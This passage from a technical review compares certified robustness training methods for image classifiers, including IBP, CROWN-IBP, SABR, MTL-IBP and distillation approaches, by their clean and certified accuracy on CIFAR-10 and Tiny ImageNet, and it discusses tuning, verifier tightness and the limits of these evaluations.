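Keeping the tighter bound until the end of training does not help at this radius. In the three CROWN-IBP settings that Kaulen and colleagues list for it, β falls to between 0 and 0.06, so training ends with almost pure interval bounds. In CTBENCH, where β stays at 1, CROWN-IBP has 48.25% clean and 32.59% certified accuracy, while IBP has 48.51% and 35.28%. Attacks limit the CROWN-IBP network's true robust accuracy to 32.77%, which is below IBP's certified accuracy. Training with the CROWN-IBP bound therefore produced a less robust network, and a weak verifier cannot explain the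 deficit.

The methods also succeed and fail on many of the same images. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Mao and colleagues counted 5,206 that none of their six networks could certify at 8/255 and 2,268 that all six could. If the networks made their mistakes independently, the expected numbers would be 766 and 18. Some images therefore seem difficult for interval-based training in general.

Another kind of network may be able to certify them. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255 for SortNet, whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant to 1 under the ℓ∞ norm. Its certified accuracy is almost five points higher than that of the best interval-trained ReLU network in the 2026 study, and its clean accuracy is in the same range. The near-tie at 8/255 is therefore a limit of the interval-based methods rather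 than of the data. SortNet has no such advantage at small radii. Its clean and certified accuracies are 67.72% and 56.94% at 2/255, and 25.69% and 18.18% on Tiny ImageNet, closer to plain IBP than to SABR or MTL-IBP.

### The weights that tuning chose

Kaulen and colleagues list settings for two or three networks from each front. The table shows the range of the main weights at the end of training. They appear to report the final κ, the weight on the clean loss, as a fraction of its starting value, so the κ rows give that fraction multiplied by the starting value.

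| Setting | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, clean-loss weight κ | 0.18 to 0.89 | 0.46 to 0.72 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| CROWN-IBP, clean-loss weight κ | 0.63 to 0.96 | 0.47 to 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| CROWN-IBP, tighter-bound weight β | 0.87 to 1 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| SABR, box fraction λ | 0.012 to 0.029 | 0.31 to 0.50 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| MTL-IBP, interval-loss weight α | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.22 to 0.50 | 0.001 |

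The values of κ, the weight on the clean loss, help explain why the older methods did better than in earlier comparisons. Many recent papers train IBP on the certified loss alone, and CTBENCH limits the clean loss to 30% of the weight. In the 2026 study, the clean loss often has more than half. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the field was wrong to drop the gradual transition from clean to certified loss.

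SABR and MTL-IBP also use less of the interval bound than before at the small radii. SABR's published box fraction at 2/255 was 0.1, and the tuned values are less than a third of that. Other settings partly offset the reduction. For example, SABR training used radii 1.14 to 1.55 times the test radius and drew attacks from an even larger region.

The settings interact, but varying one weight can produce much of the Pareto front between clean and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues took the published MTL-IBP settings, varied only the weight α over 20 values, and certified the networks with CROWN. Their full search found networks that were about as good at a perturbation radius of 8/255 and in some cases better at 2/255.

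The search limits may have affected the results at 8/255. The search allowed box fractions only up to 0.5, and the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy, 34.96%, used 0.5. CTBENCH used 0.7 and reached 35.34%. On Tiny ImageNet, the chosen values of λ and α are at or near the lower limit of 0.001, so smaller values might have done better.

### How much a better verifier could add

The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is the most that a perfect verifier could add. CTBENCH gives these gaps, in percentage points:

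| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| TAPS | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| STAPS | 1.88 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| SABR | 1.95 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| MTL-IBP | 3.28 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

At 2/255, a perfect verifier could raise the IBP network's certified accuracy to at most 56.10%. The MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is already 64.41% and could reach at most 67.69%. Better verification could therefore widen MTL-IBP's lead over IBP but not eliminate it.

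IBP's low scores at this radius come from the trained network, not from looseness in the final verification. The IBP network classifies 67.49% of the clean images correctly, and attacks lower this by 11.4 percentage points. For MTL-IBP, the figures are 78.82% and 11.1 points. Since attacks lower both networks' accuracy by about the same amount, IBP certifies fewer images mainly because its network misclassifies more of them before any attack.

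Switching to another complete verifier would also change little. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the verifier that De Palma and colleagues use. The two gave different results for only 15 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

### Compared with adversarial training

At 8/255, CTBENCH's PGD-trained network has 78.71% clean and 35.93% adversarial accuracy. Its IBP-trained network has 48.51% clean and 35.28% certified accuracy. The IBP network is provably robust on almost as many images as the PGD network classifies correctly under attack, but its clean accuracy is 30.2 points lower.

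Results under current attacks therefore do not indicate that this level of robustness requires such a large loss of clean accuracy. EDAC, a more advanced form of adversarial training, reaches 78.95% clean and 42.48% adversarial accuracy. But adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound on robustness, and the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images for either network. The comparison therefore cannot show how much clean accuracy a truly robust network must lose.

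The difference is much smaller on Tiny ImageNet. The PGD-trained network has 46.78% clean and 33.16% adversarial accuracy, while Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP network has 39.80% clean and 30.45% certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP network's clean accuracy is 7.0 points lower, but it is provably correct on almost as many images as the PGD-trained network classifies correctly under attack.

### Learning from an adversarially trained network

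Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a certified one. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. For each image, the penalty compares the student's values in the last hidden layer with the teacher's values on the clean image. The student's values come partly from an attacked input and partly from interval bounds, in the same proportions as in CC-IBP. The student therefore learns the teacher's internal representation while the CC-IBP loss keeps it easy to verify.

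The table gives averages over six runs, with clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy:

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

CC-Dist raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 points. It also clearly raised certified accuracy at the small radii, but at 8/255 the change was well within the variation between runs. CC-Dist made these gains without a tighter bound, so CC-IBP loses clean accuracy partly because of what the network learns, not only because the bound is loose.

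AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, and adds a weighted IBP loss. Cross-entropy with a fixed label keeps falling as the margin grows, but the distillation loss is lowest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the best margin between their logits is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255, and 40.06% and 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet.

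All three certified accuracies were the highest in the paper's comparison of ReLU networks. But that comparison used the CTBENCH scores for MTL-IBP and SABR, and AD-CERT no longer leads on Tiny ImageNet when compared with the fronts that Kaulen and colleagues published two months later. One of their SABR networks beats AD-CERT with 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is more than two points higher. AD-CERT still leads by about half a point in certified accuracy at 2/255.

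The same paper shows how much an implementation can matter. CC-Dist reached 59.80% certified accuracy at 2/255 when retrained in the CTBENCH code with AD-CERT's settings and teacher, compared with De Palma's average of 64.43%.

### Limits of the comparisons

The absolute scores are too high because researchers commonly choose settings using results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held back for tuning. The new fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on, but Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new data.

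Chance also inflates the fronts, because the search trains each setting only once and a lucky run can put a setting on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings with three random seeds, some dominated others. The standard deviation was at most about half a point, and they treat differences from earlier results smaller than this as insignificant. By that standard, CROWN-IBP's lead over IBP at 2/255 is significant, but many of the differences at 8/255 are not.

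The fast verifiers used in the search can also misrank networks. For IBP and CROWN-IBP at 8/255, they ranked the networks on each front in the same order as the complete verifier, but for MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation was only 0.33. The best MTL-IBP networks in that setting depend on branch and bound, so the search may have missed good ones.

Almost all these results come from CNN7 and three datasets of small images. In a preliminary test at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues tuned five architectures and found that a wider CNN7 gave very good trade-offs, although some smaller networks also reached the combined fronts. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the standard image datasets are not diverse enough for their results to transfer reliably to other data. They add that deterministic certification restricts which architectures developers can use.

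Neither study completely isolates the effect of tightness. The comparison of IBP with CROWN-IBP comes closest because their searches differ only in β, but the searches also chose different learning rates, schedules and loss weights for each method. SABR and MTL-IBP change the training loss as well as the influence of the bound. A direct test would fix the architecture and schedule, train a whole front of networks at each of several values of β, and certify every network with the same complete verifier. No one has published such a test for ℓ∞ training.
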